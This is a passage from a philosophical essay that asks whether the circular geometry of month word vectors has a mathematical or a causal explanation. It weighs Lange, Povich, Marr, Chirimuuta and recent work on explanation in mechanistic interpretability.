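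Lange (2025), in *Defending “Distinctively Mathematical” Scientific Explanations*, denies that the account has such consequences. The article rejects the charges that the account would turn every causal explanation involving mathematics into a mathematical one and that it depends on manipulating what needs explaining. Lange's 2013 paper already rules out premises that the context of the question does not treat as constitutive. This safeguard seems to give the right answer for the flagpole and the misspelt word, but it leaves much to the context, and researchers seldom say which facts about their data and training they take for granted.

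Povich (2024), in *Rules to Infinity*, tries to keep mathematical explanations while giving them a direction. He narrows the fact to be explained until it depends only on the mathematics, and he accepts statements about what would follow if a mathematical truth were false, such as that the mother could have succeeded if 23 had been divisible by three. For the months, the corresponding statement is that the vectors would have had a different shape if circulant tables had different eigenvectors. It is hard to say what shape that would be, so this seems less informative than saying what would happen if the counts were different.

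### When the symmetry is only approximate

Strictly speaking, the theorem about circulant tables does not apply to real month counts, because no real table of them is exactly circulant. The strawberry example differs because the number of strawberries is exactly 23.

The theorem that bounds the effect of deleting the month counts also covers small irregularities, so it fills the gap. When several waves share an eigenvalue, the theorem applies to the space they span, which for the months is the plane in which they form a circle.

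Suppose we raise the entry for winter and spring in the four-season table from 0.4 to 0.5 and leave the others alone. The eigenvalues of the two once-a-year waves, which were both 0.9, become 0.95 and 0.85. The plane of the circle tilts by about 5 degrees. The seasons still form roughly a ring, but it is slightly stretched.

A defender of the mathematical reading can point out that this second theorem is as necessary as the first. But its result depends on the size and position of the irregularity, which can come only from the text. The explanation of a real embedding is therefore mathematical only to a degree, unlike the explanation of the strawberries. The ideal symmetry explains the general shape, and facts about usage explain the departures from it, such as the displacement of "May" by its use as a verb.

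### Computational explanations and optima

Neuroscience also has a tradition of explaining a system without describing its parts. In his 1982 book *Vision*, David Marr distinguished three levels of analysis. The computational level specifies what a system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level specifies the representations and steps, and the implementational level specifies the physical machinery.

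The theory of word vectors is largely at the computational level. In this theory, the vectors are the best approximation to a table of word associations, whether gradient descent or a standard eigenvector routine finds them. The theory of belief states is an even better example, since it derives what any optimal predictor must distinguish, regardless of architecture.

Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, defends explanations of this sort against the view that a model in neuroscience explains only if its parts correspond to parts of a mechanism. Her main example is normalisation, in which the activity of a group of neurons scales down each neuron's response. Neuroscientists use the same formula for many different neural responses, although the biophysical mechanisms behind it can vary. Examining one mechanism therefore does little to explain why the computation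 is so common. Chirimuuta argues that efficient coding can explain why, and that this is a distinct kind of explanation.

This is a good defence of leaving out detail, but it does not show that the explanation is non-causal. A causal explanation can also ignore most details, as when we explain why a square peg does not fit a round hole without mentioning the forces between molecules. Lange makes a similar point.

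Explanations that appeal to an optimum also need a reason why the system is near it. For bees the reason is natural selection, but that reason is incomplete. Lange notes that honeycomb cells are not quite the most economical shape in three dimensions, perhaps because bees never had the neural architecture to build a better one. For word vectors the reason is training. Mathematics can show that no other vectors of the same width fit the table better, but whether the months have those vectors depends on what the training run did.

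In the simplified theory of word2vec, even this step has a proof. The causal premise is then that real training behaves like the simplified version, which the close match in analogy scores supports for word2vec. For language models the premise remains unproved, and calling their geometry optimal would hide this. The transformers trained on Mess3 give reason for caution, because the requirements of optimal prediction did not determine the fractal between the attention layer and the MLP.

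### Explanation in interpretability research

Recent philosophical work on neural networks has focused on their internal mechanisms. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that researchers who study those mechanisms should work with philosophers to clarify their concepts and explanatory strategies. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are falsifiable, concern the model itself, refer to things that exist in it, and describe the causal process from beginning to end.

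By this definition, the derivation of the month circle is not mechanistic interpretability, because it explains why the vectors have their shape without following what the network does with them. The finding that Llama adds months with decimal circles comes much closer, because the researchers traced the calculation to particular layers and neurons. The two explanations are compatible, since the derivation is about how a geometry arises and the Llama finding is about how a network uses it.

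The companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), holds that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities. The symmetry theory does well by this standard, because for the months and years a single number, σ, predicts the relative sizes of all the waves. But compression alone does not establish which of two things explains the other. A short description of the vectors could compress the counts just as well, so the standard does not answer Craver and Povich's objection.

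### How much of the dispute is about words

Lange and Woodward could agree on nearly every fact about the months and still use the word "causal" differently. They could agree that different text would give different vectors, that the theorem would hold whatever the text, and that the derivation needs both. Skow (2018), in *Of strawberries and energy conservation*, quotes Lange as saying that the difference between causal and non-causal explanations "lies in how they work". For Lange, therefore, an explanation can name causes and still count as non-causal. For an interventionist like Woodward, an explanation is causal if it names something that one could change to alter the outcome.

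Povich concludes that the distinction matters little to a general theory of explanation, because we can use both kinds to answer questions about what would have been different. This seems right for the month circle, since we should expect the same experimental results whether we call its explanation causal with a mathematical part or mathematical with causal premises.

Two disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same terms. The first is whether separate causal accounts of several embeddings leave their similarity unexplained. Lange's pendulum argument gives a good reason to think they do, and here the theorem adds something that a list of training histories could not. The second is what gives explanations their direction. Craver and Povich have the better case here, at least for trained networks, because the equations connecting counts and vectors can be solved either way and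 only the training process distinguishes cause from effect.
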